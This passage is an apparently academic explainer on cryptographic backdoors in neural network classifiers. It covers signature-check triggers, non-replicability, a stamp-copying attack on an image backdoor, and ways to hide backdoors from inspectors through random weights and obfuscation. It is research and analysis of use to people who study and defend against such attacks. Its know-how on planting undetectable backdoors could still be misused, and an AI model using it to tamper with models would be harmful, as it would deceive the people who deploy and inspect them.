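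The plain-text password is the opposite case, since seeing triggered inputs adds nothing to what the weights already reveal. A two-by-two grid shows all the combinations. Its columns separate cases by whether seeing triggered inputs helps an outsider make new ones, rather than by whether they can make new ones afterwards, because anyone who can make triggers from the weights alone can still do so after seeing some.

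| | Seeing triggered inputs doesn't help | Seeing triggered inputs helps |
|---|---|---|
| **An outsider can't make triggers from the weights** | Exclusive and non-replicable: a signature check in a model with no natural adversarial examples | Exclusive but replicable: a secret list of numbers added to every input |
| **An outsider can make triggers from the weights, at least sometimes** | Non-replicable but not exclusive: a password stored in plain text | Neither: a fixed phrase that a search of the weights sometimes finds |

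Only the top left cell gives Snoogle a secure business. In the top right, Snoogle loses its monopoly once a customer shares what they have learned with someone else. Many of the backdoors in published experiments are in the bottom right. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues' search found a working trigger in most of their language models, and someone who had seen the planted phrase could have used it in all of them.

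A backdoor with a signature check doesn't necessarily belong in the top left cell. If the classifier has natural adversarial examples as close to the original inputs as Snoogle's triggered ones, an outsider with the weights can use them to get loans approved without a signature, even though only Snoogle can produce the trigger. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the 2022 paper doesn't analyse whether people without the key can find adversarial examples as strong as the owner's.

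Bogdanov and colleagues report that one of Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors has a strength below 1. It is the lattice-based construction whose owner adds the key to every input, and Goldwasser and colleagues themselves describe it as "highly replicable". Bogdanov and colleagues credit the finding to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn but don't prove it in their paper. If it is correct, an outsider who has never seen a triggered input can efficiently outperform the owner, and the key is of very little use even while it remains secret.

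### A looser version of the definition

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* gives an informal definition before its formal one. A backdoor is non-replicable if no efficient algorithm can take a series of inputs paired with their triggered versions and generate a new pair. This definition is absolute, because it doesn't compare the attacker with an ideal one. It also doesn't mention giving the attacker the model or letting her choose which inputs the owner will trigger.

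How demanding this requirement is depends on what counts as a triggered input. If any adversarial example counts, most backdoors will fail it, however well the owner has hidden the key, because an attacker who also has the model can often find one. The requirement is much more useful if only inputs that set off the planted mechanism count. Applied to attackers who have the model, it would then rule out both the plain-text password and the secret list that one example gives away. The formal definition does not always rule these out.

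This difference affects the paper's comparison of earlier results, which lists the 2022 lattice backdoor as replicable. That is right under the informal definition, because one example reveals the key. But if outsiders can almost always do as well from the weights alone as with an example, the backdoor would count as non-replicable under the formal definition.

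## How does a signature check inside the model enforce it?

Goldwasser and colleagues add a second mechanism to an ordinary classifier. This mechanism checks every input for a hidden mark and overrides the classifier's decision when it finds one. They first build it with a simple checksum, which works as a backdoor but which other people can learn to use. They then replace the checksum with a digital signature.

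### A checksum anyone can read

The owner starts with a finished network *N* that takes *d* numbers as input. They split these numbers into *n* groups of roughly equal size and pick a secret string of *n* random bits, *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ. The checksum counts how many numbers in each group are zero or positive. The count for group *i* must be odd if *v*ᵢ is 1 and even if *v*ᵢ is 0. An input passes the checksum only if all its groups pass.

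Here is a small case with six inputs, three groups and the secret string 1, 0, 1:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 0.4, −0.2 | 0.7, 0.1 | −0.3, −0.6 |
| How many are zero or positive | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Parity (1 for odd, 0 for even) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Secret bit | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Groups 1 and 2 pass and group 3 fails. Changing −0.3 to 0.3 makes the third count odd, so the whole input passes. The owner can make any input pass by flipping at most one sign per group, without changing the size of any number.

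The owner also reserves one input, *x*ₒᵤₜ, whose sign encodes the output the owner wants. If the checksum passes, the new network outputs the sign of *x*ₒᵤₜ. Otherwise, it outputs what *N* would have output. Flipping the sign of *x*ₒᵤₜ can make the parity of its group wrong, and correcting that may take one more flip, so the owner changes at most *n* + 1 inputs.

For any given input, the chance that a randomly chosen secret string matches is 2⁻ⁿ. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that *n* could be 2,048, which makes this chance less than one in 10⁶¹⁶. Someone who can only submit inputs and read the answers almost certainly won't find the backdoor by chance, because even a billion attempts would succeed with a probability of less than one in 10⁶⁰⁷.

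All of this can be part of the network. A perceptron, the simplest kind of artificial neuron, outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. With two inputs, weights of 1 and a threshold of 2, it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". Lowering the threshold to 1 gives "or". Together with "not", these can build any calculation on bits, including the parities and the switch that chooses between the two answers.

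However, the weights then record which inputs belong to which group and what parity each group must have. Anyone who reads the weights learns the secret string and can use the backdoor just as the owner can.

A large enough set of triggered inputs also reveals the secret, because parity is a linear function of the sign bits in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Every triggered input satisfies the same *n* linear equations, so someone with somewhat more than *d* varied examples can recover them with ordinary linear algebra. If she already knows the groups, she needs only one triggered input, because she can find each group's required parity by counting the 1s among its sign bits.

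If the required parities depended on the rest of the input through a secret formula, a trigger copied from one input would fail on another. But the network must compute the required parities to check them, so the formula would be in the weights, and someone who read the weights could apply it to any input. Every check that recognises triggers with the same secret used to make them has this weakness. A signature scheme avoids it by using one key for signing and a different one for verifying.

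### Replacing the checksum with a signature

In the signature version, the input is a string of *d* bits with three parts. The last *n* bits, *σ*, are where a signature can go. The bit before them, *y*, holds the answer the owner wants, and *w* is everything else. The owner generates a signing key *sk* and a verification key *vk*, and builds *vk* into the model. If *h* is the original model, the backdoored model is

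*h̃*(*w*, *y*, *σ*) = (−1)^*y* if *σ* is a valid signature on (*w*, *y*), and *h*(*w*, *y*, *σ*) otherwise.

The backdoor key is the signing key. To trigger the backdoor on an input, Activate sets *y* to the desired answer, signs *w* and *y* together, and writes the signature over the last *n* bits. This changes at most *n* + 1 bits, so the new input is within a Euclidean distance of √(*n* + 1) of the original.

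Suppose a customer asks Snoogle for help with an application that the bank would refuse. Snoogle sets *y* to 0, because (−1)⁰ = +1 stands for approval, then signs the application and writes the signature into it. The bank's classifier verifies the signature and approves the loan. If the customer then raises the amount requested or replaces her name with a friend's, the signature no longer matches, and the classifier returns its ordinary output, a refusal.

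The bank can read *vk* in the weights and use it to check whether an application carries a valid signature, but not to sign one. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that even someone with a complete description of *h̃* cannot efficiently find an input on which it differs from *h*, since any such input would contain a forged signature. The planted mechanism therefore has the model-only exclusivity that the plain-text password lacked. An outsider may still find adversarial examples for the backdoored classifier, but she could have found the same ones for the honest classifier.

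An ordinary application almost never contains a valid signature by accident. If this happened with any meaningful probability, a forger could try ordinary applications until one worked. A user who can only submit inputs sees the same answers that *h* would give, which is why this backdoor is black-box undetectable.

Theorem 5.4 in the 2022 paper combines these results. If strongly unforgeable signatures exist, every training procedure has a backdoor that is non-replicable and black-box undetectable. The owner doesn't need the training data or control over the training, because they can add the check to a model that somebody else has already trained.

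Goldwasser and colleagues credit Garg and three co-authors with an earlier construction that used signatures to protect a classifier from adversarial examples. Legitimate inputs carried signatures that the classifier verified, so an attacker who altered an input could not supply a matching signature. The backdoor instead uses signatures to create adversarial examples that only one party can find.

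### Why triggered inputs don't help

Goldwasser and colleagues prove non-replicability by describing how the ideal attacker, who has only the model, could imitate a real attacker who has bought many triggered inputs.

The ideal attacker generates her own pair of keys, *sk′* and *vk′*, copies the model, and replaces *vk* with *vk′* in the copy. She now owns the backdoor in this copy. She runs the real attacker's method on it, and whenever the method needs a triggered input, she makes one with *sk′*.

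Snoogle and the ideal attacker each chose their keys at random and independently of *h*, so the method cannot distinguish the copy from a model that Snoogle might have sold. The method therefore succeeds against the copy as often as it would have against the real model with Snoogle answering its requests.

The ideal attacker still has to turn success against the copy into success against the original. Suppose the method receives a random application *u* and answers with a nearby application *v* that the copy treats differently. There are two ways this could have happened:

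- *v* contains a new signature that is valid under *vk′*. The method doesn't know *sk′*, so it has forged a signature, which is possible only with negligible probability.
- *v* contains no valid signature. The copy's decision on *v* then comes from *h*, and the pair is a natural adversarial example. The original model contains the same *h*, so the pair works there too.

The second case accounts for almost all the method's successes. In numbers, let *ε* be an upper limit on any efficient attacker's chance of producing a valid signature without the key. The transfer from the copy to the original can fail only if *u* or *v* contains a valid signature under one of the two verification keys, which makes four possibilities, so

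*p*(real) − *p*(ideal) ≤ 4*ε*.

If the real attacker wins 30% of the time and *ε* is one in a billion, the ideal attacker also wins 30% of the time, to within four parts in a billion. Whatever the real attacker learned from Snoogle's triggered inputs, she could have learned from triggers she made herself in a model of her own. (Installing a new key is also something an outsider might do in practice, to gain control of a copy she distributes.)

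This version of the proof uses the test in which the attacker receives a random application. With the definition as printed, the last step fails if the attacker submits a triggered input and its original in swapped order. That pair wins against the copy, where the triggered input carries a valid signature, but not against Snoogle's model, which doesn't accept signatures made with *sk′*. Barring the attacker from using received inputs in either position of the pair also fixes this.

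### When one signature can become two

The proof needs strong unforgeability because it also counts a second signature on the same *w* and *y* as a forgery.

Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, shows how an implementation can lose this property. *EdDSA* (Josefsson and Liusvaara, 2017) lists malleability, the possibility of turning one valid signature into another, among the scheme's security considerations. An Ed25519 signature includes a number *S*, and adding a fixed number *ℓ* to *S* doesn't affect the main verification equation. The specification therefore requires verifiers to reject any *S* that isn't smaller than *ℓ*.

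Not every implementation has done so. In *HS desc replay protection and ed25519 malleability*, a mailing list discussion from the Tor anonymity project, a participant observes that two implementations seemed to check only that *S* was below 2²⁵³. Since *ℓ* is slightly more than 2²⁵², *S* usually still passes that check after *ℓ* is added once.

If the bank's classifier used such a verifier, a customer could add *ℓ* to *S* in her triggered application and get a second triggered application that Snoogle never made. That would break the formal guarantee, but it would hardly hurt Snoogle's business, because the new signature works only for the application Snoogle had already signed.

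An owner who wants strong unforgeability needs to know which version of Ed25519 they are using. *The Provable Security of Ed25519* (2021) reports that nobody had previously given a detailed proof of this property for Ed25519, and that the versions in use had subtle differences backed by informal arguments.

### Fitting the check into a few layers

Verifying a signature takes many steps that depend on earlier ones. A direct translation into neurons would need at least one layer for each step in the longest chain, and a network with thousands of layers would look odd next to the one the bank ordered.

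Goldwasser and colleagues shorten the chain by having the owner run the verification procedure, write down every intermediate result, and use this whole record as the signature. The network then only has to check that each step follows from the ones before it. If a step computes "*a* and *b*", for example, the network checks that the recorded result is 1 exactly when *a* and *b* are both 1. Each check involves only a few bits and doesn't depend on the outcome of any other, so they can all take place in the same few layers. A single neuron can combine any number of results. For a thousand checks, it has a thousand weights of 1 and a threshold of 1,000.

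The message and the original signature determine every step of the record, so nobody can use the record to make a second signature from the first. The longer signature is therefore strongly unforgeable too.

This leads to Theorem 5.5, where *d* is the number of layers rather than the number of inputs, as it was before. There is a fixed number *c* such that any *d*-layer network with enough inputs can be turned into one with max(*c*, *d*) layers and a non-replicable backdoor, which the owner triggers by changing at most *n* + 1 inputs. If the original network has at least *c* layers, the backdoor adds none.

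This makes the signature much longer, because *n* now counts every bit of the record. If each step combines two bits, a procedure that reads the whole message needs almost as many steps as the message has bits. The record would then take up about half the input or more, so writing it into the input would hardly be a slight change. The theorem's statement omits this increase in length. An owner could probably shorten the record by using the first few layers to condense the message before the recorded steps begin, because a single neuron can take in any number of inputs at once.

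An appendix to the paper avoids the record altogether by choosing a signature scheme that is easy for a network to verify. In this scheme, which is based on lattice problems, a signature is a string of bits that solves a set of equations. Each equation multiplies message bits by signature bits, adds up the products with weights taken from the verification key, and requires the total to equal a given number, ignoring multiples of a fixed number *q*. The check takes four layers:

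1. The first layer multiplies every message bit by every signature bit. Because a product of two bits is 1 only when both are 1, each product needs one "and" neuron.
2. The second layer adds up the products for each equation, subtracts the required total to get a difference *z*, and computes sin(π*z*/*q*). This is 0 exactly when *z* is a multiple of *q*.
3. The third layer turns every value close to 0 into a 1 and every other value into a 0.
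4. The fourth layer outputs 1 if all the equations passed.

The backdoored network has max(*d*, 4) layers, where *d* is the number of layers in the original, so a network with at least four layers gets wider but no deeper. A message of 1,000 bits and a signature of 1,000 bits would need a million neurons in the first layer alone. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the backdoored network looks more like a naturally trained network than a general-purpose verifier would, but they could not prove that it is hard to recognise.

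### How much of the input has to change

An Ed25519 signature has 512 bits, so writing it and the bit for the desired answer into the input changes at most 513 bits. About half of the signature's bits usually match the bits they replace, so the typical number is closer to 256.

Whether this is a slight change depends on the size of the input. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, each 32 pixels wide and 32 high. With three colour values per pixel, an image has 3,072 values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for larger classifiers, has 150,528. Dilithium2, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers and a forerunner of the lattice-based standard from NIST, has signatures of 2,420 bytes, or 19,360 bits. If each value carries one bit, the largest share of values that the owner might have to change is as follows:

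| Signature scheme | CIFAR-10 image | 224 × 224 colour image |
|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 (513 bits with the answer) | 16.7% | 0.34% |
| Dilithium2 (19,361 bits with the answer) | Doesn't fit | 12.9% |

In an image, the owner can put each bit of the signature in the last binary digit of a colour value. This changes the value by at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 255, which nobody can see. A Dilithium2 signature would need more than six of the eight digits in every value of a CIFAR-10 image, leaving little of the picture.

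The loan application is a much worse place to hide a signature. A 512-bit signature takes 155 decimal digits to write, so Snoogle could not hide one in the 3.17 it added to the loan amount. Even written as text with 64 different characters, the signature would fill 86 characters of the name or address with gibberish. Goldwasser and colleagues say that in practice the input must be longer than the security parameter, and a form with five short fields is too short. A bank that accepted scanned documents or long attachments would give Snoogle far more room.

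The type of input also determines what the owner can sign. The owner could store the signature in the signs of ordinary numbers or, as Goldwasser and colleagues note, put all of it in a single number. The signature has to cover every digit of the applicant's income, age and loan amount, not just their signs. These numbers are positive for every applicant, so if the message consisted only of signs, everyone would have the same message and one signature would work for all of them.

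### A working version for images

The 2022 paper contains no experiments. In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra built a signature-based backdoor for image classifiers and measured its effect.

The system has two separate blocks, an ordinary classifier and a program that verifies signatures. To trigger the backdoor, the owner writes and signs a short message containing any text they choose, followed by the number of the image's true class. The owner then hides the message and signature in the last binary digits of the image's colour values, at positions fixed in advance. When the system receives an image, a decoder reads the digits at those positions and passes them to the verifier. If the signature is valid, the system takes the class number *l* from the message and swaps the scores of the classifier's top class and class *l* − 1, so that class *l*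 − 1 ranks first.

Ngo and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. On CIFAR-10, the clean model classified 92.26% of the test images correctly. With valid triggers, accuracy fell to 0.80%. On ImageNet, a larger collection with images scaled to 224 by 224 pixels, it fell from 80.11% to 1.03% with both Ed25519 and Dilithium2 signatures. When they put the message and signature in the wrong place, accuracy was 92.29% on CIFAR-10 and 80.11% on ImageNet. The hidden digits therefore don't lower accuracy by themselves, and the fall comes entirely from the verifier.

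Accuracy with valid triggers should have been exactly zero under the published algorithm, because the system always ranks class *l* − 1 first when the true class is *l*. The paper doesn't explain why accuracy was about 1% instead. The backdoor may have failed to activate on about one image in a hundred. This makes little difference to the attack, but it suggests that the implementation doesn't always follow the algorithm.

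These accuracy figures don't test the cryptography, because an attacker who replaced the verifier with a plain password check would get the same fall in accuracy. The experiment does show that the changes fit into real images without visible effect and that the system still recognises them. The owner must supply the image data directly, after any rescaling, and a single wrong pixel is enough to prevent activation.

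The check also slows the model down. For Dilithium2 on ImageNet, reading the message and signature out of the image took up to 25.8 times as long as classifying it with ResNet-18. The ratio was lower for larger networks, and Ngo and colleagues expect that decoding different parts of the image in parallel would reduce it further. They report these times for images that activate the backdoor, but their algorithm has to decode every image to check for a signature, so ordinary images should be slow as well. A user who compared the running time with that of a clean ResNet-18 would have good reason to be suspicious. Black-box undetectability doesn't cover this, because it is defined only in terms of the model's answers.

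Because the verifier is a separate program, the experiment does not test the theorem about network depth. If a user fixes the layout of the network and accepts only weights from the trainer, as in Gu and colleagues' scenario, the owner cannot add a decoder and a verifier. To backdoor that user's model, the owner would have to encode the whole check in the weights. The 2022 paper shows that this is possible in principle but does not test it.

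### Copying the stamp

Ngo and colleagues also state a theorem that their kind of backdoor is non-replicable, but their own image attack doesn't appear to have this property. They don't discuss the problem or report testing for it, but it follows from their published algorithm.

The signature in the image attack covers the text and the class number but not the picture. Suppose an outsider has one triggered photograph of a cat and an untriggered photograph of a truck. In CIFAR-10, cats are class 3, so the message contains a 3 and the system classifies the cat photograph as class 2, a bird. The outsider copies the last binary digits from the stamped positions of the cat photograph to the same positions in the truck photograph.

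When she submits the truck, the decoder reads the same message and signature as before. The verifier accepts them because the owner did sign that message. The system then ranks class 2 first and classifies the truck as a bird. She has made a new triggered input without using the signing key or forging a signature.

She doesn't need to know exactly where the stamp is. If she has the cat photograph from before and after the owner changed it, she can compare the two to find roughly which area to copy. If she has only the altered one, she can copy the last digit of every colour value into the truck photograph without visibly changing it.

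The copied stamp always produces the class "bird", so it changes the answer for every image except those the classifier already classifies as birds. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so one stamp should work on about nine images in ten. A second stamp, taken from a triggered image with a different class number, would work on the remaining images.

The theorem doesn't rule this out because its proof assumes that an input consists only of a message and a signature. Any input the attacker hasn't received must then contain a new message or a new signature, and either would be a forgery. In the experiment, however, the stamped regions make up at most about 5% of the bits in a CIFAR-10 image and 2% of those in an ImageNet image. Anyone can change the remaining bits freely, and each change gives a new input with an old signature.

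Whether the attack also fails the formal definition depends on the classifier. In an ordinary ResNet-18, natural adversarial examples may already make *p*(ideal) high, so the stamp adds little. In a classifier without such weaknesses, the stamp would raise an outsider's chance of success from almost nothing to about 90%, so the backdoor would clearly be replicable.

The same paper's scheme for proving ownership of a model doesn't have this flaw. In that scheme, the owner converts the whole trigger image into the message and signs that message, so a signature from one image doesn't work for another.

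The image attack could do something similar. A CIFAR-10 image has 24,576 bits. The owner could reserve 512 of them for an Ed25519 signature and sign the other 24,064, including a few that hold the desired class. The signature would be the same length as before, because Ed25519 signatures are always 512 bits. A signature copied from the cat photograph to the truck photograph would fail, because the signed bits differ. The customer could still submit the cat photograph as often as she liked, because non-replicability doesn't prevent anyone from reusing a triggered input they already have.

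Signing everything makes the trigger fragile, because changing any bit of the image invalidates the signature. Goldwasser and colleagues mention that an owner could make the backdoor tolerate small changes by using error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits so that the original can be recovered from a slightly damaged copy. But an outsider could then slightly alter a signed image to create a triggered input that the owner never produced. This would work only for images very close to a signed one, so she still couldn't move the trigger from a picture of a cat to one of a truck. The owner has to accept more of these unsigned variations if the triggers are to survive larger changes.

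## Can the backdoor also be hidden from someone who reads the weights?

A bank that finds a verification key in its classifier can't sign anything with it, but the key is evidence that somebody tampered with the model, and the bank can refuse to use that model. The backdoor's owner therefore wants to stop other people both from using the backdoor and from noticing it. A signature check achieves only the first goal. Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide the check from someone who reads the weights, and they accept that such a person may notice the backdoor.

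Training on loan applications would not normally produce anything like the block of neurons that verifies signatures. Eggen and colleagues think this block is easy to find by inspecting the weights, though nobody has proved that every version of it must be easy to find.

Researchers have since found several ways to hide a backdoor from people who have the full weights. Most of these methods use a trigger that anyone can reuse after seeing it once.

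### What a hidden backdoor has to resemble

White-box undetectability compares two training procedures, an honest one and one that plants a backdoor. An inspector receives the complete description of a model that came from one of them, and either raises an alarm or doesn't. Her advantage is

|P(alarm, given a backdoored model) − P(alarm, given an honest model)|.

If an inspector flags 52% of backdoored models and 50% of honestly trained ones, her advantage is the difference, 0.02. The backdoor is white-box undetectable if every efficient inspector has a negligible advantage.

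Under this definition, a backdoored model only has to look like the models the honest procedure produces, and these may be quite unlike the models people use in practice. A backdoor is easier to hide when the chosen procedure produces models that already contain a lot of random numbers or unreadable code.

### A secret direction among random weights

Random Fourier features, a method that Rahimi and Recht proposed in 2007, leaves much of the network random. The network has one hidden layer, whose weights come from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) and never change. Only the last layer learns from the data. The classifier's decision is the sign of

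Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ)),

where ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ is the sum of the inputs multiplied by the random weights *g*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ is a random shift, and *w*ᵢ is a trained weight. Each cosine is called a feature.

To plant a backdoor, the owner picks a key *bk*, a list of numbers as long as the input. They then choose the random weights so that every ⟨*g*ᵢ, *bk*⟩ is very close to a whole number plus a half. With the key (1, −2), for example, the weights (0.7, 0.1), (−0.3, 0.6) and (1.1, −0.7) all qualify, because their inner products with the key are 0.5, −1.5 and 2.5.

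The owner triggers the backdoor by adding the key to the input, so that *x′* = *x* + *bk*. This turns the angle inside every cosine by some number of full turns plus half a turn. Full turns have no effect and a half turn reverses the sign, so every feature changes sign, and so does their total. This happens whatever the trained weights *w*ᵢ are, so the backdoor would still work if a buyer chose the method for training the last layer, even one designed to resist adversarial examples. The reversal is not quite exact, so Goldwasser and colleagues have to assume that the original total is not too close to zero.

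Weights chosen in this way follow the usual bell curve in every direction at right angles to the key. Along the direction of the key, they bunch into thin, evenly spaced layers, which is why cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Someone who knew the key's direction would see the layers immediately, but nobody knows an efficient way to find that direction when there are many dimensions.

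The proof of undetectability uses this difficulty. Suppose the bank had an efficient test that recognised these backdoored models. It could take lists of numbers that were either ordinary or layered, install them as the hidden layer, train the last layer normally, and run the test on the result. This would tell it which kind of numbers it had, but telling them apart is at least as hard as certain lattice problems that cryptographers believe even quantum computers cannot solve efficiently. If they are right, no efficient test for these backdoors exists.

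The owner can also limit how much of the input the trigger changes. For an input of *d* numbers, the key has at most *d*^(1/*c*) nonzero entries and a length of 2*d*^(1/(2*c*)), where *c* is a whole number the owner chooses. With a million inputs and *c* = 3, the trigger changes 100 of them and has a length of 20. But the layers then exist only among the weights for those 100 inputs, so the lattice problem that protects the backdoor has about 100 dimensions rather than a million. A smaller trigger therefore makes the backdoor easier to find, and the proof doesn't give a size that is safe in practice.

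In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built this backdoor with two standard Python libraries. Their statistical tests detected no difference between backdoored and clean models. Anyone who sees the same input with and without the trigger can reuse the trigger.

The backdoor is easy to copy for much the same reason that it is hard to see. The network has no component that checks who altered an input. It responds to one particular change to any input, whoever makes it.

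### When outsiders do better without the key

The key may not even be worth stealing. Bogdanov and colleagues say this backdoor's strength is below 1, but they don't include a proof. A rough calculation, which neither paper contains, makes the claim plausible.

Suppose an outsider changes the input in a random direction by a distance *r*. The correlation between the old features and the new ones is then about

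*e*^(−2π²*r*²).

For *r* = 1, this is about three in a billion, so the new features are practically unrelated to the old ones. The total is then as likely to be positive as negative, so the decision should flip about half the time. An outsider who tries a few random changes of length 1 will probably find one that works. The owner's key always has a length of at least 2, and in the example above it is 20. Restricting the outsider to 100 inputs doesn't change the calculation.

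The owner still has a change that works the first time, which is a small advantage over someone who has a copy of the model and can test as many changes as she likes. The construction shows that an owner can hide a backdoor completely from efficient inspectors, but not that the backdoor gives the owner any power that other people lack.

### A wider bell curve

Goldwasser and colleagues describe another hidden backdoor for networks built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network without the backdoor has a single layer of ReLUs with random weights, and it approves an application if the ReLUs' average output is above a threshold.

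The owner draws the weights from a bell curve that is slightly wider in one secret direction *s*, which involves only a few of the inputs. To trigger the backdoor, they add *λs* to the input, where *λ* sets the size of the change. This spreads out the weighted sums that enter the ReLUs, which raises the ReLUs' average output because they keep positive sums and set negative ones to zero.

For an ordinary input of length 1, the sums have a standard deviation of 1, and the average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The trigger raises the standard deviation to about

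√(1 + *λ*²(1 + *θ*)),

where *θ* is the extra variance in the secret direction. If *λ* = 2 and *θ* = 1, this is 3, and the average output rises to 1.20. The backdoor works in only one direction, turning refusals into approvals.

Its undetectability depends on the planted clique problem. In a large network of people, any two know each other with probability one half. Somebody secretly picks a group and introduces all its members to each other. Cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm can detect this if the group is much smaller than the square root of the population. This guarantee is weaker than the one for random Fourier features because, as Eggen and colleagues point out, the inspector's advantage shrinks towards zero as the network grows, but not fast enough to be negligible in the cryptographic sense.

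Comparing a single input before and after the change again reveals the trigger. But an outsider may not need the trigger, because this simple network responds to the size of the input. If she multiplies every number in an ordinary application by three, she moves it a distance of 2, the same as the owner did, and the average output also rises to 1.20. Rescaling every input to length 1 first would block her method. The owner's trigger would still raise the average, but only to about 0.54.

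Two papers from 2026 adapt this approach to image classifiers of the kind people use:

- Choudhary and colleagues plant a backdoor in trained classifiers that sends over 93% of triggered CIFAR-10 images to the owner's chosen class. They prove that no efficient test can distinguish the result from a copy of the clean model with random noise added to its weights, provided that a related statistical problem is hard. Eggen and colleagues object that training would not naturally produce this noisy copy. Anyone who has seen the trigger can reuse it.
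- Eggen and colleagues themselves amplify a direction that a trained classifier already uses to tell two classes apart. Their attack succeeds consistently with almost no loss of accuracy. They conjecture that it is undetectable but don't prove it. Anyone who has seen the trigger can reuse it on other images of the class it was made for.

### Obfuscating every model

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing at a similar speed but is very hard to understand. An owner could try to hide a signature check by obfuscating the whole classifier. This would keep the backdoor exclusive. Obfuscation doesn't help anyone forge a signature, since a forger with the readable version could obfuscate it herself.

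Goldwasser and colleagues considered this idea and doubted that it would work. They had in mind indistinguishability obfuscation, which has a precise but limited guarantee. If two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. For instance, *a*(*b* + *c*) and *ab* + *ac* always give the same result, so if the shorter formula were padded to the length of the longer one and then either was obfuscated, nobody could tell which one the programmer had started from.

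This guarantee doesn't directly cover a backdoored classifier. Ordinary training produces a readable list of weights, so an obfuscated network would stand out among normally trained ones. The guarantee also applies only to programs whose outputs always match, and the backdoored classifier's output differs from the clean one's whenever an input carries a valid signature.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* avoids the contrast with ordinary networks by assuming that honest trainers obfuscate their networks too. In its "honest obfuscated pipeline", the trainer trains a network in any way they like, converts it into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit, and turns the result back into a network for delivery. The paper argues that a company might have good reasons to do this, because readable weights can reveal trade secrets or parts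 of the training data. A bank that expects an obfuscated network would not be suspicious of one.

That leaves the inputs on which the two classifiers disagree. Cryptographers have a standard way to deal with such differences:

1. The owner adds a password to the signature check. They pick a random string *s* of 128 bits and stretch it into a string *t* of 256 bits using a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm whose output nobody can efficiently tell from truly random bits. The classifier stores *t*, and the backdoor opens only for an input that contains both a valid signature and a string that stretches to *t*.
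2. Now imagine a classifier that is identical except that *t* is truly random. An inspector who could tell the two classifiers apart could also tell the generator's output from random bits, which is infeasible.
3. The generator can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so almost certainly no password stretches to a random *t*. The backdoor in the imagined classifier can never open, and its outputs match those of the clean classifier on every input.
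4. The guarantee of indistinguishability obfuscation now applies. Once both are obfuscated, nobody can efficiently tell the imagined classifier from the clean one.

The real backdoored classifier therefore looks like one whose backdoor can never be activated, which in turn looks like a clean classifier. Every customer who buys a triggered input learns the password *s*, but the password alone doesn't let her make another, because each new triggered input also needs its own signature.

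*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors* proves that a backdoor can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. But undetectability protects the owner only from inspectors who have no triggered inputs. In the version described here, a customer who compared two of the owner's triggered inputs would find the same password in both, which is good evidence of a backdoor.

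The 2024 paper identifies a setting in which the limited guarantee is enough, but it doesn't show that the 2022 doubt was wrong. Obfuscation still can't make a backdoored network look like one from ordinary training, and the paper describes it as unlikely that anyone could get the same guarantees for every training procedure.

That setting is far from practical. Bogdanov and colleagues describe existing methods of indistinguishability obfuscation as inefficient in practice, and the 2024 paper calls its own constructions "purely theoretical". Even before obfuscation, converting a network into logic gates makes it enormous. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes several thousand gates, so a network with a million weights, tiny by current standards, would need several billion. And if other suppliers deliver ordinary weights, a bank could reasonably ask why this one scrambled its model.

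### A first layer built around its key

Bogdanov and colleagues hide their backdoor in a layer of random weights, and their guarantee covers even inspectors with unlimited computing power. In their honest networks, the first layer multiplies *n* inputs by a table of random weights, *A*, to give a smaller number, *m*, of outputs. To plant a backdoor, the owner first chooses the key *z*, a random list of +1s and −1s, and then draws each row of *A* from the usual bell curve, on the condition that the row's weighted sum with *z* is close to zero. Adding *z* to an input therefore hardly changes the first layer's outputs, which are passed to the later layers.

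This doesn't look suspicious because honest tables have such lists too. There are 2ⁿ possible lists of +1s and −1s, so many that a few will by chance give sums close to zero in every row. Finding one in a given table is hard if certain lattice problems are hard. The owner avoids the search by starting with the list and building the table around it.

The proof requires three things of the network:

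- The first layer must consist of random bell-curve weights, have fewer outputs than inputs, and stay fixed during training.
- The later layers must neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink the differences between their inputs. If they could shrink them, an outsider might find two inputs with nearly the same output without having to solve the hard problem in the first layer.
- The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, such as the brightness values in a digital image. If fractions were allowed, anyone could use ordinary algebra to find a change that the first layer ignores completely, because it has fewer outputs than inputs.

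The condition on the later layers excludes most ordinary classifiers, because a network with ten output classes usually has to narrow towards the end, and narrowing erases differences between inputs.

Under these conditions, no inspector has an advantage greater than about √(*m*/*n*), up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. With a million inputs and 1,000 outputs, √(*m*/*n*) is about 0.03. A fast algorithm for lattice problems would expose the backdoor based on random Fourier features, but not this one. An inspector who could find *z* would also find similar lists in honest models, so finding *z* would be little evidence of a backdoor.

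However, 0.03 is not negligible, and Bogdanov and colleagues show that a simple test gets close to the limit. The inspector squares all the weights in the first layer and adds them up. Each row contributes *n* on average in an honest table, but about *n* − 1 in a backdoored one, because the backdoored weights have almost no component in the direction of *z*. The backdoored total is therefore lower by about *m*, compared with a standard deviation of √(2*mn*).

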